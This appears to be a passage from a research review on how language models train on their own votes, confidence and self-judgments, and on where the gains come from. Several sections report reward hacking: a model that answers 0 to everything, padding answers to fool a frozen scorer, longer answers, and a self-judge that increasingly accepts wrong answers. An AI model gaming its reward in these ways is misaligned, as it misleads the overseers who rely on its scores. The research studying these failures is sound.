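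The 3B model's 6.8% on MMLU-Pro is worse than random guessing, since the questions have up to ten options. When Zhang, Wu and colleagues put five worked examples in the model's prompt before EMPO training, it scored 35.3%, slightly more than it did after EMPO. On larger models, EMPO beat this kind of prompting by 3.3 points at 7B and 7.4 points at 14B. On this test, then, EMPO gave the 3B model no gain that a better prompt could not have produced, and its advantage over prompting grew with model size.

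Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues measured the effect of format by training the same model with a reward for putting its answer in the right format, whether or not the answer was correct.

| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Multiplication | Linear equations |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.1% | 44.0% |
| Format reward | 82.6% | 55.3% |
| Most common answer | 94.8% | 60.0% |

On linear equations, the format reward alone produced 11 of the 16 points gained. On multiplication it produced 3.5 of nearly 16, so most of that gain came from the vote. Each score is the best that the run reached on the test set during 100 training steps, which gives every trained model an advantage over the untrained one. The comparison with the format reward is fairer, because both runs had that advantage.

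The team also tested other models on programming, where Llama 3.2 3B again improved little. Its score rose from 21.1% to 24.3% on 123 problems, a gain of four problems, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points between runs. Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 23% to 38%. Both were instruction-tuned models from the same maker, so the contrast agrees with the ordinary loop's results on lightly tuned Llamas. Alibaba's 3B Qwen model for coding gained 7 points, so the weak result may again be due more to the Llama model than to its size.

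Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, three of them about confidence rewards. Most of the papers reported starting scores well below the official Qwen figures, so it was unclear how much the training had helped.

### What became of the majority-vote gains

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes for longer. The model generated 32 solutions to each problem and received a reward of 1 for each solution that matched its most common answer. Accuracy on unseen competition problems roughly doubled at its peak, and early gains were similar to those from training on true answers.

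On the hardest training set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on true answers kept improving the model. The reward jumped when accuracy collapsed because the model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which guarantees perfect agreement. On an easier set, the collapse came after more than two passes through the data.

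*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes the same thing in a Qwen2.5-3B model, which, after 846 steps on science questions, gave the final answer 0 to unrelated problems. In one response, it correctly worked out that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose and then answered 0. Every sampled response answered 0, so each earned full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines under majority voting for Qwen models of 1.7B, 3B and 8B, so a somewhat larger model does not prevent the problem.

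According to *No Free Lunch* (2025), confidence rewards improve base models early in training, but performance later falls below the starting level. Instruction-tuned models gain little at any stage. This may be because much of the early gain comes from learning to respond properly, which instruction-tuned models can already do.

Shafayat and colleagues found three remedies. They could stop training at the peak, and 1% of the problems with known answers was enough to locate it. They could train only on the third of the problems where the votes agreed most. Or they could take the majority answers from the starting model once and keep them fixed, which stabilised training at a similar level of accuracy.

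Keeping the reward fixed had the opposite effect on INTUITOR. When Zhao and colleagues measured confidence with the frozen starting model, the model in training learned to raise its reward by adding an extra, already solved problem to its answers, and accuracy collapsed after about 100 updates. Measuring confidence with the current model prevented this. The results probably differ because a frozen scorer, unlike a stored answer, still responds to what the model writes and can therefore be exploited.

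### Why wrong votes can still teach

For a single prompt, majority voting can't correct a mistaken majority. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proposition that the majority-vote reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is right. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain that training on votes still works at first because each update adds up the changes from many prompts, so a wrong vote matters only if it pushes the model in the same direction as other wrong votes.

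They compared updates based on votes with updates based on true answers in five models of 1.7B to 8B. After a correction for sampling noise, the two pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error, in every model. On the 76 prompts in one batch where the majority was wrong, the update based on votes still made correct answers more likely in 82% of cases. The size of the misdirection, relative to the update from true answers, is

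$$R=\sqrt{\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}}$$

- $\varepsilon$ is the share of prompts with a wrong vote, and $B$ is the number of prompts in the update.
- $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of one prompt's error and of one prompt's correct contribution.
- $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how far the errors, and the correct contributions, point the same way across prompts. Zero means that they share no direction.

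Suppose 30% of votes are wrong, errors and correct contributions are equally large, and $\rho_g$ is 0.02, which is about what the team measured in a 4B model. If the errors share no direction, $R$ is 0.48 with 16 prompts and 0.22 with 256, and keeps shrinking as the batch grows. If the errors align as much as the correct contributions do, $R$ never falls below 0.3.

In experiments, randomly reversing up to 30% of true labels left the direction of the update intact, but reversing the same share by a rule based on answer length changed it. A self-judge that favours long answers makes this length-based error on every prompt. This may be why a crude vote can train a small model better than the model's own written scores do.

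Wilson and colleagues don't claim that votes can replace true answers throughout training, and their run with true answers ended ahead of their run with votes. A model that answers 0 to everything is an extreme case of a shared error. Wilson and colleagues measured how closely errors aligned at the start and after 10 and 20 steps, long before Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed.

### Which runs reach publication

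Teams often don't publish failed runs, so the number of reported successes is weak evidence of how often small models improve. *Absolute Zero* (2025), in which a model sets itself programming tasks that a computer can check, is one of the few papers with an appendix on attempts that didn't work.

Researchers who propose a method also have a reason to choose favourable models and weak comparisons. Most of the successes here used Qwen models, and Alibaba may have given them more relevant pre-training than other companies gave theirs. The same incentive can exaggerate the failures of rival methods. *Co-rewarding* presents its own method as more stable than majority voting, so the researchers had less reason to tune the voting runs well. The collapse that Shafayat and colleagues report is stronger evidence, because it happened to the method they were proposing.

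These biases matter less for claims about what is possible than for claims about what is typical. One sound success would show that a 3B model can learn from its own answers. The multiplication result comes close to that, since it beat the format reward in repeated runs. Grad2Reward's 1.5B model also improved by judging itself, though the criteria came with the dataset. Neither experiment used the five-point written score of the original loop.

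## Where the improvement comes from

A higher score after self-rewarding training has at least four possible explanations. The model may more reliably give good answers that it could already give sometimes. The improvement may have come from help outside the loop. The model may have learned to give answers its grader favors, and part of the increase may be luck. All four can apply to the same run, and each suggests that different starting models and seed data will do well.

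### One try against 32 tries

To look for ability that Gemma 3 4B already had, Qi and colleagues counted how many problems it solved in one try and how many it solved at least once in 32 tries. The 32-try count is a rough measure of which problems the model can solve at all, whereas a user sees the result of one try. They made both counts before self-training and after each of three rounds, on the logic puzzles and on MATH500.

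| | Puzzles, one try | Puzzles, 32 tries | MATH500, one try | MATH500, 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.0% | 78.0% | 75.8% | 93.8% |
| After round 1 | 40.7% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 94.2% |
| After round 2 | 43.3% | 78.2% | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| After round 3 | 44.1% | 78.8% | 78.3% | 94.0% |

If a model solves a puzzle with probability $p$ per try, it solves it at least once in $k$ tries with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. At $p$ = 30%, success in 32 tries is practically certain, so raising $p$ to 45% adds 15 points to the one-try score and almost nothing to the 32-try score. Raising $p$ from 1% to 5% adds only 4 points to the one-try score but 53 points to the 32-try score. The model's one-try score rose by 13 points while its 32-try score rose by less than 1, so most of the improvement must have come on puzzles the model already solved fairly often. The theory of sharpening predicts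 this, and Qi and colleagues interpret the result that way.

The 32-try score is a flawed measure on these puzzles, however, because lucky guesses count. Guessing every role at random would solve almost every two-person puzzle in 32 tries and 12% of eight-person puzzles. Across all group sizes, guessing would score about 60%, so luck could account for much of the model's 78%. A trained model that keeps repeating the same answer also makes fewer different guesses, which would lower its 32-try score and could hide some new skill. Guessing rarely works on MATH500, but the starting model already scored 94% there, so it had little room to improve. Because the two tests have different weaknesses, their agreement is more convincing than either result alone.

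Sharpening also fell well short of the accuracy achievable on the puzzles. One-try accuracy was 44.1% after three rounds with the model's own labels, but 53.2% when the team used oracle labels for the second round.

### When the starting model overtakes the trained one

Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, ran a similar test on tasks with an exact checker and no larger model. Each task gives the model two examples of a text edit, such as reformatting a name or a date, and the model has to write a short program that makes the edit. An interpreter then runs the program on examples the model hasn't seen. Strozzi trained Qwen3-4B in rounds to imitate its own programs that passed.

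Self-training raised the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in eight tries by 6.4 points in one round and 2.3 in the next. On a harder set, which needed longer programs than those in training, the share rose by 3.2 and 3.9 points. But when Strozzi allowed 64 tries, the starting model did better than the trained one in all four training runs, on both sets of tasks.

The starting model can overtake the trained one over many tries only if training made some rare solutions rarer. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten tasks per try, and training raises this to 60% on five of them and cuts it to 0.5% on the other five. Average success in one try triples from 10% to about 30%, but average success in 64 tries falls from nearly 100% to 64%.

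Strozzi also measured how much unused ability the samples contained. A second copy of the model, trained to predict which candidate programs would work on unseen examples, chose among eight candidates for each task. This raised the share of tasks solved by 9.1 points, all from tasks on which the candidates disagreed. The model that wrote the programs hadn't changed, so the gain came entirely from programs it could already write.

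Self-training may not always be limited in this way. Strozzi cites ProRL, where much longer reinforcement learning raised the success rate however many tries the model was given, and the model solved problems that the starting model had always failed. Strozzi suggests that the limit comes from running only a few rounds of imitation, with no incentive to explore. The ordinary self-rewarding loop also runs for a few rounds and has no such incentive, so the sharpening results probably apply to it better than ProRL's do.

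### What the original run gained and lost

Yuan and colleagues' results also suggest sharpening, although they did not count successes over many tries. The win rate rose in most subjects but not in mathematics, so they concluded that the training mainly helped the models "better utilize their existing knowledge".

Scores fell on seven of nine standard benchmarks between the seed model and the end of round 2.

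| Test | Base model | Seed model | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 80.2% | 78.1% | 72.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 57.4% | 57.5% | 53.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 85.3% | 85.0% | 83.3% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 50.7% | 53.0% | 49.3% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 82.8% | 82.9% | 80.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.8% | 60.3% | 57.7% |
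| Natural Questions (facts) | 25.3% | 35.5% | 31.9% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 68.9% | 69.3% | 69.4% |
| OBQA (elementary science) | 60.2% | 57.6% | 58.4% |

Scores fell by an average of 2.6 points over the nine tests. On GSM8K and Natural Questions, the loop reversed part of the gain from the seed data. The seed data raised the Natural Questions score by about 10 points, and the two rounds of self-graded training then lowered it by 3.6.

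Yuan and colleagues expected scores to stay level or drop, because their training prompts had little to do with these tests. They also point out that several of the tests take the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer, which may not reflect what it would write. This is a fair defence for ARC-Challenge but not for GSM8K, where the model has to write out its answer. The flat MMLU score suggests that the model didn't lose much general knowledge. Still, a loop that taught new reasoning should have clearly raised at least one of these scores, and none rose by more than a point.

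One result is harder to explain by sharpening. On AlpacaEval, the win rate rose most on requests that GPT-4 had rated 5 to 7 out of 10 for complexity, not on the easiest ones. However, the model may already have known enough to answer those requests but organised its answers poorly.

### Help that came in from outside

The original loop was less self-contained than its name suggests. At least five inputs came from people or from other models.

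| Outside input | Where it entered |
|---|---|
| 3,200 human-written answers that people had ranked best | Instruction seed data |
| Human rankings of other Open Assistant answers | The filter on the 1,630 grading examples |
| The five-point scale, written by the researchers | Every score that the self-judge gave |
| Prompts written by Llama 2-Chat 70B | Both rounds of self-graded training |
| Claude 2's comparisons on 253 validation prompts | The decision when to stop each round |

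None of these inputs was used to label the preference pairs. Claude 2's influence was probably small because it compared checkpoints only every 200 training steps, and one pass over round 1's 3,964 pairs took about 248 steps at 16 pairs per step. Unless the team made many passes, Claude 2 had few checkpoints to compare.

The human rankings probably mattered most, since the loop did much worse without the grading examples filtered using those rankings. The loop is still useful because it applies a small amount of human judgment to many new answers.

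### A stronger judge than teacher

A month after the original paper, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) questioned the gains of related methods in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. Developers at the time often tuned a model on answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, then had the stronger GPT-4 label pairs of answers for preference training. The second step usually brought a large improvement, but Sharma and colleagues suspected that it only made up for the first step's use of a weaker model.

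They used about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. In the standard recipe, they tuned each model on GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of the prompts, then applied DPO to the rest, using GPT-4's preference labels. This often raised the win rate by more than 10 points over tuning on GPT-3.5's answers alone. But for every model they tried, tuning on GPT-4's answers with no preference training did as well as the standard recipe or better. When GPT-4 both wrote the tuning answers and labelled the pairs, preference training added little or nothing.

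A model that judges itself could still improve even if AI feedback works only when the judge is stronger than the source of the tuning data. In the original run, volunteers wrote the instruction seed data. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people often write worse answers than the ones they would choose. A 70B model that has read far more than the volunteers' answers could similarly recognise better answers than the ones it learned to imitate.

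The same study found that the starting model mattered much more than the pairs. Sharma and colleagues trained Llama 7B and Mistral 7B on pairs made from their own answers and on pairs made from each other's, with GPT-4 as the judge throughout. Against an older OpenAI model, Llama reached a win rate of 45.0% with its own pairs and 47.6% with Mistral's, while Mistral reached 71.1% with its own pairs and 68.5% with Llama's. Changing the model moved the win rate by more than 20 points, compared with less than 3 for changing the pairs. Even a strong outside judge evidently couldn't raise the weaker model's performance very far.

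### Learning from weak pairs

Later work has shown that preference training can help without a strong judge or strong answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained an 8B Llama model, already tuned to follow instructions, on pairs of answers from two smaller Qwen models. They labelled the 3B model's answer better and the 1.5B model's answer worse, without checking either. Across 11 benchmarks, the result matched Tülu 3, which started from the same model but trained on answers from much larger models, with GPT-4o as the judge. They found that the better answers only had to be about as good as the starting model's own. Beyond that, the size of the quality gap within each pair mattered most.

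Another of their experiments is closer to the self-rewarding loop. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 50,000 prompts and paired each answer with one from a 3B model in the same family.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9% |
| Imitating its own answers | 62.7% |
| DPO, its own answers better than the 3B model's | 64.3% |
| DPO, the 3B model's answers better than its own | 63.2% |

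The model improved even though no answer in the data was better than what it could already write. But the gain was only 0.4 points, and the labels contained the outside information that the larger model is usually better. A self-judge has to rank two answers by itself, and both come from the same model, so the gap in quality between them is likely to be smaller. This may be why the amended loop in the size sweep, which took its bad answers from the seed model, did better than the ordinary one.

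These results weaken the claim that AI feedback needs a judge stronger than the teacher, but outside help could still explain the gains in particular runs. In the size sweep, for example, GPT-4o graded the evaluation seed data and also scored the finished models. The self-judge may have learned some of GPT-4o's preferences from those gradings and then rewarded answers that matched them, which would raise the benchmark scores whether or not people preferred the answers. Nobody has measured how much of that experiment's gain came this way.

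### Longer answers

A model is especially at risk of learning to please its evaluator when a language model supplies both the training labels and the final scores. In the original run, the average length of answers on AlpacaEval grew from 1,092 (presumably characters) to 1,552 after round 1 and 2,552 after round 2. Length grew faster in round 2, but the win rate rose by about the same amount in both rounds. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that length may have contributed to the gains and left open whether their models could learn to exploit their own rewards.

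A slight bias toward longer answers in the self-judge would be enough to cause this, because DPO can amplify a consistent difference between the better and worse answers far beyond what the training examples contain. Geng and colleagues showed this with a 3B Llama model that used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After DPO on pairs in which the better answer had three headings and the worse one had two, it used 81.1. Training the model to imitate the three-heading answers reduced the average to 4.4, and DPO on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at 6.1.

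Longer answers can't explain all the gains from self-rewarding training, since several runs also improved on the length-controlled win rate. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, though, correcting for length removed nearly all of the gain. Length is also only the easiest flaw to measure, and a model can learn to make wrong answers look right.

### Convincing wrong answers

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured this directly with school mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. Gemma 3 12B wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without seeing the correct solutions. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones, trained the model on these pairs with DPO, and tested it on 256 new questions. Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by requiring a fixed answer format that left little room for reasoning.

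Zhou repeated the training five times, changing only the random numbers. The table compares the share of answers the self-judge accepted with the share that were correct. The last column comes from three repeats with a different kind of judge.

| Run | Accepted by the self-judge, before and after | Correct, before and after | With the amended judge: accepted and correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
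| 1 | 65.2% to 81.3% | 24.2% to 23.4% | 21.1% and 21.1% |
| 2 | 65.6% to 86.3% | 24.2% to 23.4% | 25.8% and 25.8% |
| 3 | 65.2% to 59.8% | 24.2% to 23.0% | 23.1% and 23.1% |
| 4 | 65.2% to 81.6% | 24.2% to 25.4% | Not run |
| 5 | 65.2% to 64.1% | 24.2% to 24.2% | Not run |

In runs 1, 2 and 4, the self-judge's acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points while accuracy stayed the same. It accepted 54% of wrong answers before training and 75% to 82% afterwards. Someone who saw only its scores in run 2 would wrongly conclude that the model had become much better at mathematics. The other two of the five runs showed no significant change, so a self-judge doesn't always lead to this kind of reward hacking.

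A different judge, Qwen3-4B, also accepted more of Gemma's wrong answers after training in runs 1 and 2. It accepted 61.7% and 63.8% of them, up from 34.5% before training. In run 3, where the self-judge had not become more lenient, Qwen3-4B accepted 31.0%. An evaluator from another company is therefore only a partial safeguard. This matters for chat benchmarks too, since language models assign nearly all of their scores.

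In a separate experiment with Qwen3-4B, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones and kept everything else the same. The judge's acceptance rate did not drift from true accuracy, and accuracy rose by 3 points. This suggests that the self-judge's labels, not DPO itself, caused the inflation.

### A judge that answers first

The remedy was to make the judge, Qwen3-4B, write down its own answer first and accept only a match. It then accepted 1.2% of the trained model's wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when Zhou told it to recompute the solution while grading. Qwen3-4B could solve most of these problems when allowed to reason, but seeing a plausible answer seems to have swayed it.

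For the amended runs with Gemma, Zhou had Qwen3-4B solve each problem without seeing Gemma's answer. The acceptance rate then stayed equal to the true accuracy, so the better labels prevented the model from exploiting its judge, but its accuracy in mathematics didn't improve. These runs are also a weaker test of what a model could do alone because they used an external judge.

The remedy also needs a final answer that can be matched exactly, so it doesn't work for most chat requests, and it needs a judge that can solve the problem. On programming tasks, Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 candidate programs and compared how often the judge accepted its pick with how often the pick really worked. Answering first reduced this gap from 37.8 to 22.7 points for an 8B judge, but increased it from 58.8 to 63.7 points for a 1.7B judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong.

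Simple arithmetic limits how far a judge can overrate a model:

$$\text{accepted}-\text{correct}=(1-a)\,f-a\,m\;\le\;1-a$$

- $a$ is the share of answers that are correct.
- $f$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts.
- $m$ is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects.

The judge can overrate a model only on wrong answers, so the gap between the judge's score and the model's accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. At 24% accuracy, the limit is 76 points, and run 2's gap reached 63. When Qwen3-4B could reason before answering, it got 84% right on a related test, and the gap was only 9 points. Size alone did not prevent a large gap. With reasoning suppressed, Qwen3 models from 1.7B to 14B all answered fewer than half the questions correctly, and their gaps were between 53 and 64 points.

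### What a frozen model seems to learn

Some reported gains may be measurement noise. To check for this in *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) put an untrained copy of the model through the same tests as the trained ones. Any improvement measured in this frozen copy can't be real, so its result serves as the null, and a trained model's gain is evidence of improvement only if it exceeds that null.

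The team used Qwen3-8B and 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition. One popular statistic is the share of problems that a model solves at least once after training, among those it failed on every attempt before training (128 attempts in this study). Researchers have taken these new solutions as evidence of new ability. But a frozen copy of the model, which received no training, solved 7 of 25 such problems (28%) when the team tested it again.

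This happens because a model can fail a problem 128 times and still be able to solve it. A model that solves a problem once in 200 tries on average has a 53% chance of failing 128 times in a row, and a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128 tries. Across 110 comparisons between evaluations of the untrained model, the average was 17.6% and the highest value was 36.4%. Three self-training runs that used majority votes scored 16.7%, 19.2% and 36.4%, all within the untrained model's range.

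Requiring two successes instead of one did not solve the problem. The null fell to zero in the first comparison but was 5.8% over all 110 comparisons. Xu and colleagues therefore dropped such thresholds. They pooled 11 evaluations of the untrained model, giving 1,408 tries per problem, and used an exact statistical test to decide whether each problem's success rate had really risen. This test detected no improvement in the frozen model.

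### How much of the gain survives

Xu and colleagues applied the test to several kinds of training, each with three rounds on the same problems. One kind used the model's solutions that agreed with its own majority vote, and another used its solutions with correct answers. For comparison, they trained on correct solutions written by a much larger model. The table counts 22 problems as rarely solved, meaning the untrained model solved each at most five times in 1,408 tries.

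| Source of the training solutions | Change in accuracy (points) | Problems improved, of 60 | Rarely solved problems improved, of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own majority vote, run 1 | +3.3 | 19 | 2 |
| Own majority vote, run 2 | −1.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Own majority vote, run 3 | +0.7 | 4 | 0 |
| Own solutions with correct answers | +1.8 | 11 | 2 |
| Larger model, run 1 | +13.0 | 36 | 10 |
| Larger model, run 2 | +14.7 | 37 | 11 |
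| Larger model, run 3 | +15.8 | 33 | 8 |

Majority voting produced an average gain of 0.8 points, and one of the three runs made the model worse. Some improvements on individual problems passed the test, but 24 of the 27 in those runs were on problems that the model had already solved more than five times, which is again sharpening. The larger model's solutions improved many more of the rarely solved problems, which suggests that outside help can improve results on problems where self-training mostly can't. However, on the ten problems that the untrained model never solved, the difference between the two methods was too small to be significant.

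On a set of 1,163 medium-difficulty problems, each of the two kinds of self-training also made the model fail between 88 and 106 that it had previously solved. A frozen model typically fails 8 problems it had previously solved. Average accuracy still rose by 5.6 points in one of the self-training runs. The losses in the original run's benchmarks may have a similar cause.

Xu and colleagues tested one model family for three short rounds, and none of their runs used a written self-judge, so their results don't show how much of a chat win rate is chance. A rough check suggests that sampling noise can't explain the original run's gain. Its win rate rose by 10.5 points, and the standard error of that difference over 805 prompts is at most about 1.8 points. The choice of seed labels also had a much smaller effect, moving the final score by 2.6 points in the experiment that repeated its whole procedure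 three times.

Smaller gains may be noise, especially when researchers report the best of several rounds. If four equally good models' scores differ only by independent noise with a standard error of 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 1.5 points above their true level on average. Many of the differences between models with 3B to 8B parameters are no larger than that.

### What each explanation predicts

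If the loop mainly sharpens, its gains should depend on the gap between a model's performance in one try and in many. On the puzzles, that gap was 47 points for Gemma 3 4B, and self-training gained 13. On MATH500, the gap was 18 points and the gain was 2.5. Gains should therefore rise as starting models become strong enough to produce good answers to sharpen, then shrink as models get most things right in one try. Seed data should help until it has brought out the model's ability to answer and judge, and add little after that. The experiment that varied the number of labels fits this, since its results plateaued between 2,000 and 6,000 labels.

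If the improvement comes instead from outside help, a model already as good as the source of that help should gain nothing from it, so the loop's gains should shrink as starting models catch up with that source. Better seed data should raise the final score but reduce what the loop adds, as happened when Sharma and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5's answers with GPT-4's.

On tasks with right and wrong answers, a more accurate starting model has less room to get high scores from its judge for wrong answers. Chat has no such limit, and a model that writes better may even be more persuasive. Seed data would help in chat by correcting the judge's consistent biases, such as favoring longer answers. But if the seed gradings come from the same model that later evaluates the answers, they could raise the scores without making the answers better.

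Gains due to chance should not consistently favour any starting model or seed data, and they should vanish or change sign when someone repeats the run. Repeating a run is expensive for large models, so a lucky result is less likely to be recognised as luck at 70B than at 3B. The original 70B run and the 70B run in the size sweep each trained their model once.
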